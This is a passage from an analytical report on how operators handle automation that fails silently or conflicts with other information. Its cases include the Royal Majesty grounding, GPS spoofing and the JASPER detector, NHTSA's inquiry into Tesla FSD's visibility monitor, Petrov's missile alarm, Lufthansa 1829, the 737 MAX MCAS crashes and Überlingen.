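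Mauro and colleagues argue that pilots should learn which data each mode uses, and they give altitude from the captain's radio altimeter as one example. The Turkish crew knew that this altimeter was wrong, but not that the autothrottle was using it. If they had known, they might have disconnected the autothrottle.

Sense-making explains why the word RETARD did not alarm anyone on that flight. The crew expected low thrust and falling speed, and for a minute they got both. Over-trust may also have contributed, since nobody was watching the speed when it fell below the selected value. The displays gave the autothrottle's mode only as a single word and never showed which altimeter it was using, but they did show both pilots the falling speed.

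A message that the stall warning had become unavailable would have been a more practical remedy for its silence on Air France 447 than giving pilots more knowledge. Pilots can learn which sensor feeds the autothrottle, but they can hardly memorise every speed below which a computer ignores a reading, which the message would have made unnecessary. The message might not have saved the aircraft, because the crew had already gone 54 seconds without mentioning the warning itself.

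## What happens when the automation does not report a degraded sensor?

On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and the crew received no message that the warning had become unavailable. When the automation doesn't report a degraded sensor, operators have no report to accept or reject. Most assume the sensors are fine, because on almost every other trip without a report, they were.

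They have good reason to, since a monitor's silence is strong evidence against any fault that it can detect. The trouble is that the operator gets the same silence in very different situations:

| What is happening | Example |
|---|---|
| The monitor has checked the sensors and they are healthy | Almost every flight or drive |
| The monitor cannot detect this kind of fault | Two angle-of-attack sensors frozen at nearly the same value |
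| The monitor detects the fault too late | A car's cameras blinded by glare just before a crash |
| The warning has stopped working | The stall warning on Air France 447 |
| The monitor gives a report that nobody notices | The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* |

In every row except the first, something is wrong and the operator gets either no warning or an unhelpful one. In a silent failure, the automation keeps running despite a fault and alerts no one. The operator then has to find the fault unaided, and the complacency experiments suggest that people are bad at this when they have other tasks to do.

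### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard and later ran aground. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 1997 report, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about an hour after departure, and the receiver lost the satellites. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. The estimate did not correct for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

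The receiver did report the change. It chirped for about a second, much like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed two small codes, DR for dead reckoning and SOL to show that it had no satellite solution. It also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. But another company had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions.

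The autopilot also compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would have given an alarm if the two had moved apart. Both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The check failed for the same reason that a pilot can't detect a faulty probe by comparing two displays that it feeds.

Every hour, the officers plotted the GPS position on a chart. The autopilot was keeping the GPS's estimated position on the planned route, so each point they plotted lay on that route even as the ship drifted off it by an average of half a nautical mile an hour. A second receiver, which used radio transmitters on land, was working and would have shown the difference, but the officers treated it as a backup and did not compare its position with the GPS position. The depth alarm might also have warned them if it had not been set to zero metres.

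On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the shipping lane to Boston. The radar showed a buoy at about the right time and place, and he took it for the lane buoy, although he couldn't read its markings because of glare on the water. That buoy marked a wreck. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts later reported lights where there should have been none, and then white water ahead. At about 10.25 that night, the ship ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

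The crew had failed to notice the change for about 34 hours. The NTSB blamed their over-reliance on the automation, as well as the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The design deserves a large share of the blame. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, so they looked at the receiver around 34 times while it was displaying the two codes, and each time it showed the latitude and longitude as usual. If the position had gone blank, they would have discovered the fault within an hour.

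The officers' other mistakes are easier to understand given that the automation did not report the degraded sensor. An officer who trusts the displayed position will explain away a missing buoy as a poor radar echo. If the GPS display had been blank, the same officer would probably have started trying to find the ship's position.

### A false position that looks healthy

The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* detected that it had lost the satellites, but a receiver misled by GPS spoofing has no such loss to detect. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* distinguishes two kinds of deliberate interference with satellite navigation: jamming, in which stronger signals drown out the real ones, and spoofing, in which somebody transmits fake signals that mislead the receiver.

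A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a fake signal that arrives ten microseconds late makes a satellite seem three kilometres further away. Many receivers check whether the distances to the different satellites are consistent, which can catch one bad satellite. A spoofer who fakes all of the signals consistently can pass this check, just as two sensors frozen at the same value can outvote a healthy one. The receiver then shows a plausible but wrong position with a normal status.

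Jamming is easier to notice because the receiver usually loses its position, but noticing it doesn't guarantee a safe flight. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, describes a medical flight that hit a mountainside in New Mexico in May 2026, killing four people, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. The authorities had warned pilots to expect the jamming. Experts said the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators do not expect to identify the cause until 2027, so it is too early to blame the jamming.

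According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a regional safety report from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, lists 36,253 reported cases of GPS interference from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 for every 1,000 flights. Jamming accounted for 25,756 of them, up 58 per cent, and spoofing for 10,497, up 375 per cent. Spoofing was therefore reported about once in every 4,500 flights.

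The true number is probably much higher, because reports depend on crews noticing and recording what happened, and spoofing is designed to go unnoticed. A separate workgroup estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in the month from mid-July to mid-August 2024, while the ICAO reports average about 500 a month. The two counts cover different areas and use different methods, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much goes unreported. Both counts are also two years old.

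### How false terrain warnings teach crews to ignore real ones

GPS spoofing can leave one system silent while causing false warnings in another. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground, and warns the crew to pull up if a mountain is in the way. If the position comes from a spoofed receiver, the system may check the wrong part of the map. If the fake signals also corrupt the altitude, the crew can get an urgent, false terrain warning while cruising several thousand feet above the highest mountain on Earth, with no report that GPS is wrong.

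In the cruise, crews are right to dismiss the warning, but they may get used to doing so and also dismiss it on an approach among mountains. This is a particularly bad form of the cry-wolf effect. The ICAO and workgroup figures don't include a separate count of terrain warnings, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that crews who have just crossed a spoofed region get a false terrain warning on one approach in 100, and are truly heading for a mountain on one approach in 100,000. In 100,000 approaches, crews would get about 1,000 false warnings and one real one, so a pilot could fly for a whole career and hear only false ones.

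Even so, the pilot should climb every time. By the rule for acting on doubtful reports, a warning with a one-in-1,000 chance of being true is worth obeying if a crash is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a needless climb, which it is. But the pilot learns the opposite from experience, because every needless climb uses extra fuel, causes a delay and has to be explained to air traffic control, and no climb ever turns out to have been necessary. A crew could also switch off the terrain warning in a spoofed region to stop the noise. If they forget to switch it back on, they will get no terrain warnings for the rest of the flight, even over mountains.

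### JASPER

One remedy is to give crews the missing report. ESA's project page, *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)*, describes a German device intended to tell pilots when somebody is interfering with their satellite navigation. The project's nine-month first phase began in September 2025. The German Aerospace Center, DLR, supplies a receiver that it has tested in flight, and the manufacturer f.u.n.k.e. Avionics is working out how to turn it into a certified product. The two organizations are starting with the Airbus A320 and are in contact with Lufthansa, Eurowings and Condor.

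The developers presented the results of this phase on 22 October 2026, according to the Polish news report *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (Spider's Web, 2026). JASPER is not yet in service. The warning would appear on the electronic flight bag, the tablet that pilots use for charts and documents. DLR has also built a tablet app, CoSAA, that works with a small extra receiver and shows in real time how trustworthy the navigation signals are.

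JASPER's advantage is evidence that the aircraft's own receivers lack. Suppose it detected 95 per cent of the spoofing in the invented example. Of the 1,000 false terrain warnings, 950 would come with a spoofing alert and 50 without. If the one real warning came on a flight without spoofing, a terrain warning with no spoofing alert would have about a one-in-50 chance of being real, instead of one in 1,000, and crews might take it much more seriously.

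The same alert could also lead pilots to dismiss a real terrain warning because they assume spoofing caused it. An aircraft with a false position is more likely than usual to be off course, perhaps near high ground. JASPER does not replace the aircraft's existing receivers or stop the interference, so the terrain system would presumably keep using the false position while the tablet displayed its warning. The procedure that comes with the alert will therefore matter a great deal. Because the device is an addition to the cockpit, its alert may also be off to one side, where a busy crew could overlook it, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* overlooked two small codes.

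Once crews are used to JASPER, they will also come to take the absence of an alert on the tablet to mean that GPS is fine, even when someone has found a form of spoofing that JASPER cannot detect.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A driver may have only seconds to notice a failure that the automation does not report, compared with the hours a ship's officer may have. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises and takes over when necessary. In 2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Low sun, fog and dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added a monitor to detect a poor view and alert the driver. The US road safety regulator calls this monitor the degradation detection system.

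The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* notes that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The investigation now focuses on a different possible defect, that the monitor fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

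By then there were nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice closing the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

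A car that relies only on cameras has little to check them against. Its monitor presumably has to detect a poor view using the same images that glare or dust has degraded. If the car also had a radar that could still detect the vehicle ahead, the radar's readings would at least conflict with the cameras'. NHTSA has asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

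The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla submitted its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six. In its companion notice of the same title (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated monitor and said it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

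Nine crashes among millions of cars cannot show how often the monitor fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. The failure rate also depends on how far people drive on FSD in glare, fog or dust, which nobody outside Tesla knows. The monthly mileage that NHTSA has requested will not show this, because it is broken down by driving mode and model, not by weather.

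### Why the seconds matter

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks, among other things, for the time between these events when visibility deteriorates:

| Interval | Why it matters to the driver |
|---|---|
| From the obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it | Neither the car nor the driver has a warning yet |
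| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | The car has information about the danger that the driver may lack |
| From first detection to an alert | Any delay here uses up time the driver could have had |
| From the alert to disengagement | The driver has this long to take over before the car stops helping |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash | In a real crash, this shows whether the alert came in time to be of use |

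An invented example shows how little time the driver has to respond. A car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, when a dust cloud comes into view 300 metres ahead with a stopped lorry inside it. FSD does not detect the lorry or slow down. The driver brakes two seconds after the alert, and the car then needs 75 metres to stop.

| | Prompt alert | Slow to recognise dust | Slow to alert |
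|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise the dust | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Further time to the alert | 1 second | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Distance left at the alert | 180 metres | 90 metres | 90 metres |
| Result | Stops with 45 metres to spare | Hits the lorry at 84 km/h | Hits the lorry at 84 km/h |

The delays in the last two columns affect the driver in the same way but have different remedies. If recognition is slow, Tesla needs a better monitor. If the alert is slow, the monitor already had the information, and Tesla could fix the delay by passing it on sooner. NHTSA requested separate intervals, which should allow it to tell these problems apart. It also asked whether the car brakes or slows down by itself at or before disengagement, which would give the driver more time.

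The driver's reaction time matters just as much. With the prompt alert, a driver who needs four seconds to react instead of two would still hit the lorry at about 48 kilometres an hour. NHTSA has therefore asked which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on and how they affect a driver's ability to step in.

Drivers may miss even a timely alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have had a decent reason, since drivers would soon learn to ignore a chime that sounded every time the sun was low. But drivers notice a silent alert only if they are looking at the screen, and in the chemical plant experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, people mostly ignored yellow warnings. NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they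 caused the system to miss more real cases. Another question is which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. A list of those conditions would be more useful to a driver than an overall detection rate, because it would show when the lack of an alert is no evidence that the sensors are working well.

### Tesla's position

Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers marked parts of its first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response is entirely confidential. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Even if that is right, the capability may not help in fog or dust, which hide the road from the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to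 assess whether the capability would have helped in each crash.

Tesla's website says that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA lists 15 public statements that give a different impression and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

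These statements matter because drivers can usually see fog for themselves, and a driver who knows that fog blinds the cameras has a reason to take over even without an alert. But a driver who has read that the car can handle whiteouts will take the lack of an alert in fog as proof that the system is working. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

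Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The engineering analysis still appears to be open, and NHTSA has so far published concerns about the monitor but no finding that it is defective.

### Can a display reveal a silent failure?

If the monitor cannot detect its own failure, a display might still help the driver notice it by showing what the car has detected and its planned path. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. All of them had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year and either owned a car with driver assistance or knew how such systems work.

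The researchers divided the drivers into four groups according to what was projected onto their view of the road. One group saw no extra information. Another saw coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected. A third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the line. Half of each group drove by day and half by night, so each combination of display and time of day had six drivers.

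Each driver met six silent failures on an urban route. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The car gave no alarm, but the box that should have been around the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both. Drivers took over by braking or turning the wheel.

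The drivers took over in 186 cases and failed to do so in 32, with an average of only 1.1 seconds left. With 48 drivers and six events each, there should be 288 cases, but these counts total 218, so about a quarter are missing. If the missing events differed from the rest, the true success rate could be quite different.

The display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. But in questionnaires after each event, drivers shown boxes alone rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display. The average rating was 5.2 and the highest was 7. Higher awareness ratings were associated with more successful takeovers. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware.

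That is plausible but uncertain, because the drivers rated their awareness after they had either taken over or failed to. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably feel more aware than one who hasn't, whatever the windscreen showed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The experiment also had so few drivers in each group that it may have failed to detect a direct benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

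The results for trust are more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than those with no display, by about 16 points with the path alone and 21 with the boxes as well. The average rating was 46. They trusted it more even though it failed in every event they rated. Perhaps they appreciated being able to anticipate its mistake. But as with confidence displays, higher trust is poor evidence that a display helps.

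When the system misses a pedestrian, the driver has to notice that a box is absent, whereas a green line running through the pedestrian is a visible sign of trouble. Even so, only the boxes clearly raised awareness above the level with no display, and adding the line to them lowered it again. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display was too cluttered. Boxes around everything else on the street may also have made the one unmarked pedestrian stand out.

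Darkness and hidden hazards had much clearer effects than any display. In the researchers' model, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and drivers had 0.6 seconds less to spare. Hidden hazards reduced that margin by a further 1.1 seconds compared with visible ones. The paper discusses a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers were more aware in the dark, but its results show lower awareness at night.

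These drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to expect the car to miss something. They still failed to take over in about one case in seven. Drivers on ordinary roads may go for months without a silent failure, so they would probably fail to take over more often.

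## What happens when operators disagree with the automation and override it?

Operators override automation when they act against its assessment or take a function away from it, such as when a driver brakes because the car has missed a pedestrian. Braking is easy, but an override is much harder when an operator has two conflicting sources of information and can't see directly which is right.

The operator has to notice the conflict, decide which source is wrong, know how to remove it, have the authority to do so, and act in time. Each of these steps has failed in a real event:

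| Step | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | The A320 crew at Perpignan didn't know that ice had blocked their angle-of-attack sensors |
| Decide which source is wrong | The Perth crew blamed angle of attack for an airspeed fault |
| Know how to remove it | The Superjet crew had no procedure for two bad angle-of-attack sensors |
| Have the authority | A Soviet officer's instructions told him to judge a missile alert from the computer's output |
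| Act in time | The Turkish Airlines crew reached full thrust after the aircraft had stalled |

If an operator completes each of the five steps nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, the operator completes all five only 59 per cent of the time. Making one step certain raises that to 66 per cent. A better display may therefore do little for a crew that also lacks a procedure.

Three days before the Perpignan flight, a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, according to FlightGlobal. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude. The crew had no sign of this, so they had no reason to override the automation.

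### When two displays disagree

In *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) studied how crews decide which source to believe. Fifteen airline crews flew a simulated route from New York to Miami and back with two weather displays. One imitated the aircraft's own radar, which covers the area ahead. The other used NEXRAD, a network of ground radars that shows whole storms and their surroundings.

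Each crew faced six possible storms. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each one, the crew had three and a half minutes to decide whether to change course. Sometimes both displays showed the storm and sometimes only one did. The researchers dropped three crews because the weather display was not synchronized with the simulator, which left 288 decisions by 12 crews.

Two airline captains wrote an answer key giving the best decision at each point, putting safety first, then passenger comfort, then economy. The crews' decisions matched the key 171 times, or 59 per cent of the time. The odds of a correct decision were about half as high when only the onboard radar showed the storm as when both displays did, and about four times as high when only NEXRAD showed it.

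Crews trusted the onboard radar more than NEXRAD and were far less likely to turn away from a storm that only NEXRAD showed. The captains who wrote the answer key presumably wanted them to stay on course in most of those cases. When only the onboard radar showed a storm, crews probably turned away more often than the captains recommended. Yet they rated their confidence in those decisions at 90 out of 100, compared with 87 for the NEXRAD-only storms, where they did best.

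These results are less alarming than the 59 per cent figure suggests. The crews chose to change course 189 times, so many of their errors may have been needless detours that would only have wasted fuel. The four decisions about each storm were also linked, since a crew that chose badly at 160 miles tended to stick with that choice, so 288 decisions by 12 crews are much weaker evidence than 288 independent ones. Unlike on a real flight, the crews never flew the detours or consulted air traffic control.

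*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports what 108 airline, corporate and private pilots said about information conflicts they had experienced in real cockpits. Conflicts about weather were the most common, typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified app on a tablet. Most pilots trusted the certified source, citing its accuracy and reliability, how recent its data were, and what they knew about it.

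When explaining why they would act on the certified system, pilots mentioned trust, but also that they had been trained and were required to use it, and that it indicated the more hazardous situation. A pilot may therefore act on a source without believing it is the more accurate of the two. The survey relies on pilots' own accounts and doesn't establish how often the source they chose was right.

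Acting on the more hazardous indication is usually sensible because a needless detour does far less harm than a flight through a thunderstorm. A fault report with a 9 per cent chance of being true can be worth acting on for the same reason. But the rule fails when the response to a false danger is itself dangerous. For example, a pilot who lowers the nose because of a false stall warning just after take-off may hit the ground.

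### Petrov and the missile alert

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. By his own account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), a siren sounded, a screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Within minutes it had reported five missiles.

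Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. He told the BBC that he had never been certain, and put the odds at 50-50.

He was suspicious partly because the alert was so strong. A detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that this one could have passed them all under the circumstances. In 2015 he told TIME, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms". But if all the checks used the same satellite signal, as seems likely, one misleading signal could have passed them all. The alert's "highest" reliability would then have been misleading, just as two frozen sensors can agree closely and both be wrong.

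He also had evidence from outside the satellite system. According to Physics Today, the more reliable ground radar showed nothing out of the ordinary. This was very weak evidence at first, because real missiles would have needed several minutes to come within the radar's range. It became good evidence of a false alarm only after that time had passed.

Petrov knew more about the system than most operators know about theirs. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time fine-tuning the early-warning software. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. According to its catalogue entry, King's Collections' *Interview with Stanislav Petrov* (2007) covers the system's difficulty in telling missiles from satellites and spots of light.

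His authority was less clear. The decision was his, but the protocol required him to base it on the computer's output, and the radar operators were only a support service. He thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have confirmed the alarm.

If the odds really were even, calling the alarm false was the right choice only if confirming a false attack would have done more harm than dismissing a real one, which it very likely would have. Soviet forces planned to retaliate even after a first strike, so the country could still have responded after a late warning, while confirming a false alarm could have moved both sides closer to war.

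Petrov made a good judgement under terrible pressure, but popular accounts probably go too far in crediting him with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it. Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching anything.

### Lufthansa 1829

The A321 that dived after leaving Bilbao in 2014, when two frozen angle-of-attack sensors outvoted a healthy one, was Lufthansa flight 1829. Its crew stopped the dive quickly but took almost an hour to remove the cause. The times come from BFU:

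| Time after the autopilot came off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The nose drops, and the co-pilot pulls back on the stick |
| About 45 seconds | The captain takes over and pulls the stick fully back |
| 1½ minutes | The aircraft is level again at about 27,000 feet |
| 7 minutes | An automatic message sends all three angle-of-attack values to technicians on the ground |
| 20 minutes | The crew describe the problem to the technicians |
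| 32 minutes | The crew switch off air data unit 3, the healthy one, and nothing changes |
| 48 minutes | The technicians suggest that sensors 1 and 2 may be frozen |
| 55 minutes | The crew switch off unit 2, and the aircraft flies normally |

The captain first overrode the automation before the crew knew the cause of the problem. He held the stick more than halfway back to stay level, which kept the aircraft safe while they looked for it. They checked their airspeed against the values expected for their attitude and engine power and found it correct, which ruled out the fault that icing most often suggests. They then found no suitable procedure in the emergency handbook.

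Holding the stick back might not have worked for long if the aircraft had flown faster. Airbus later warned that a crew might be unable to stop the nose from dropping even with the stick fully back.

The technicians had the values that exposed the fault 41 minutes before they told the crew about it. It is unclear when anyone first looked at those values. The crew's mistake with unit 3 did no harm, because the flight control computers had already rejected that unit and were not using it.

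A procedure that would have worked on Lufthansa 1829 already existed, but it applied to other aircraft. EASA (2012) had approved it for blocked angle-of-attack probes on A320-family aircraft with certain modifications. If the nose went down uncontrollably despite a fully pulled stick, the crew should keep one air data unit on and switch the other two off. Airbus explains that a different type of cover plate had caused the earlier problem and that airlines had since removed those plates. It was reasonable to think the danger had passed, since the 2014 event is the only undue activation with the original plates in more than 300 million flight hours.

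This procedure spares the crew the hardest step, which is deciding which sensors are frozen. With any two units off, the computers can't compare values, so they switch to alternate law and the protection stops. The crew lose the protection against a real stall, but that is a minor loss when the protection is pushing the aircraft into a dive.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

One bad sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX caused repeated nose-down pushes, unlike the continuous push that two bad sensors caused on Lufthansa 1829. A function called MCAS lowered the nose at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used a single angle-of-attack sensor and worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people.

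An earlier crew had successfully overridden the automation. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook with a false stall warning and the stabiliser repeatedly moved to push the nose down. The crew followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and switched off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser. According to FlightGlobal, Indonesian investigators thought that knowing about the sensor repair "may have helped" the crew. The crew then flew on to Jakarta with the stall warning still active, a choice the investigators considered highly unusual.

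After landing, the pilots reported several faults, but not the stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches. Mechanics therefore didn't learn what had made the flight dangerous, and the crew of flight 610 took off in the same aircraft the next morning.

The captain's stall warning began as the nose left the runway. Messages soon warned that the two airspeeds and the two altitudes disagreed. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the 737 has separate instruments and computers for each pilot, so the crew must work out which side is wrong. Only the captain's column was shaking, which suggested that the fault was on his side. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's speed. Just as an automatic voice was warning of low airspeed, the controller read a ground speed of 322 knots from radar, which made it very unlikely that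 the aircraft was close to a stall.

The crew could have learned from this evidence that the stall warning was false, but not what was moving the stabiliser. The captain called for the airspeed checklist, and the first officer was still working through it several minutes later. They never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser. Fortune (2018) points out that a decades-old procedure would have stopped the motor with two switches.

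If the autopilot pushes the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the column trips a switch that stops the stabiliser motor. But MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. This made the fault harder to recognise, because a pilot who didn't know which function was moving the stabiliser couldn't predict whether pulling back would help. Boeing's manuals and training didn't mention MCAS, so the Lion Air crew had no way to know which function it was.

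The captain kept control by pressing a thumb switch to move the stabiliser back each time MCAS pushed the nose down. He did this through 21 activations without telling the first officer. When he handed over the controls to deal with something else, the first officer didn't move the stabiliser back far enough. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for at least 23 seconds, and the first officer moved it nose-up for about 10. He also pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was OK.

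The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticises Boeing's assumption that pilots would deal with such a failure quickly. AirInsight reports that the committee concluded Boeing had concealed a test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. On Lion Air 610, ten seconds of automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units, nearly halfway to the position it had reached just before the crash. A pilot that slow would first have had to recover from a whole activation.

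Most 737 MAX aircraft also lacked a working alert to tell pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019), but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. About 80 per cent of operators had not bought that display, including both airlines in the accidents. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reports that Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that the alert wasn't necessary for safety, and did not tell the airlines or the regulator.

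BloombergQuint's *Lawmakers Rip Boeing and FAA for Roles in Flawed Max* notes that the Indonesian investigators cited the missing alert as a factor in the Lion Air crash. The alert might not have helped the crew much in the air, because they already had several messages about disagreements and it would not have shown which sensor was wrong or that MCAS was using it. It might have been more useful the night before, when the earlier crew could have reported it, giving mechanics a reason to test the sensor.

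The Ethiopian pilots could not save their aircraft, although Barshi and colleagues say they supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. They cut the power to the trim motor, but could not turn the manual trim wheel because the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast. They appear to have restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. An override that works at low speed may not work by the time a crew has diagnosed the problem.

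### When the automation was right

Overriding automation can also be the wrong decision, so these cases don't show that operators should do it more often. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system correctly told its crew to climb. The crew overrode the system, the aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

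The Tupolev's crew noticed that their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb while the controller was telling them to descend, but they followed the controller and kept descending. The 757's pilots also descended, as their own system had instructed. The two systems exchange signals to select opposite directions, so the instructions would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The controller did not know about either instruction and told the Tupolev again to descend. The aircraft collided less than a minute after his first call.

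The Tupolev crew had an understandable reason to trust a controller who could see both aircraft on radar, and their rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it. The system can still be wrong, but when two crews have only seconds to coordinate, they are safer if both already know which instruction to follow.

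Less dramatic harm is easy to find in experiments. In one by Berger and colleagues, people rejected too much of an AI's correct advice, and in one by Lee and Moray, some operators stayed in manual control for too long. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often an override is right, because nobody hears about the far more common occasions when an operator accepts a correct instruction and nothing happens.

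### Time, evidence and means

The cases differ in more than the operators' skill:

| Case | Time | Independent evidence | Means of override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | 23 minutes until he was sure | Ground radar, and knowledge of the software | A phone call | Correct override |
| Lufthansa 1829 | 1½ minutes to level off, then most of an hour | Attitude and power, and technicians with the sensor values | Stick held back, then two units off | Safe landing |
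| Lion Air, 28 October | Most of a 90-minute flight | Knowledge of the sensor repair | Two cut-out switches | Safe landing |
| Lion Air 610 | About 9 minutes after the first push | The first officer's instruments, and ground speed from radar | Thumb switch, flaps or cut-out switches | Crash |
| Überlingen | Less than a minute | Little the crew could check in time | Continuing to descend | Collision after a wrong override |

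The Lion Air 610 crew had more time than the Lufthansa captain needed to level off, and a simpler permanent remedy than his crew eventually used. They also had a temporary remedy, because MCAS could not act with the flaps down. The Lion Air captain lowered the flaps after MCAS first pushed the nose down, and the pushing soon stopped, but the crew raised them again about two minutes later. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the crew had left them extended.

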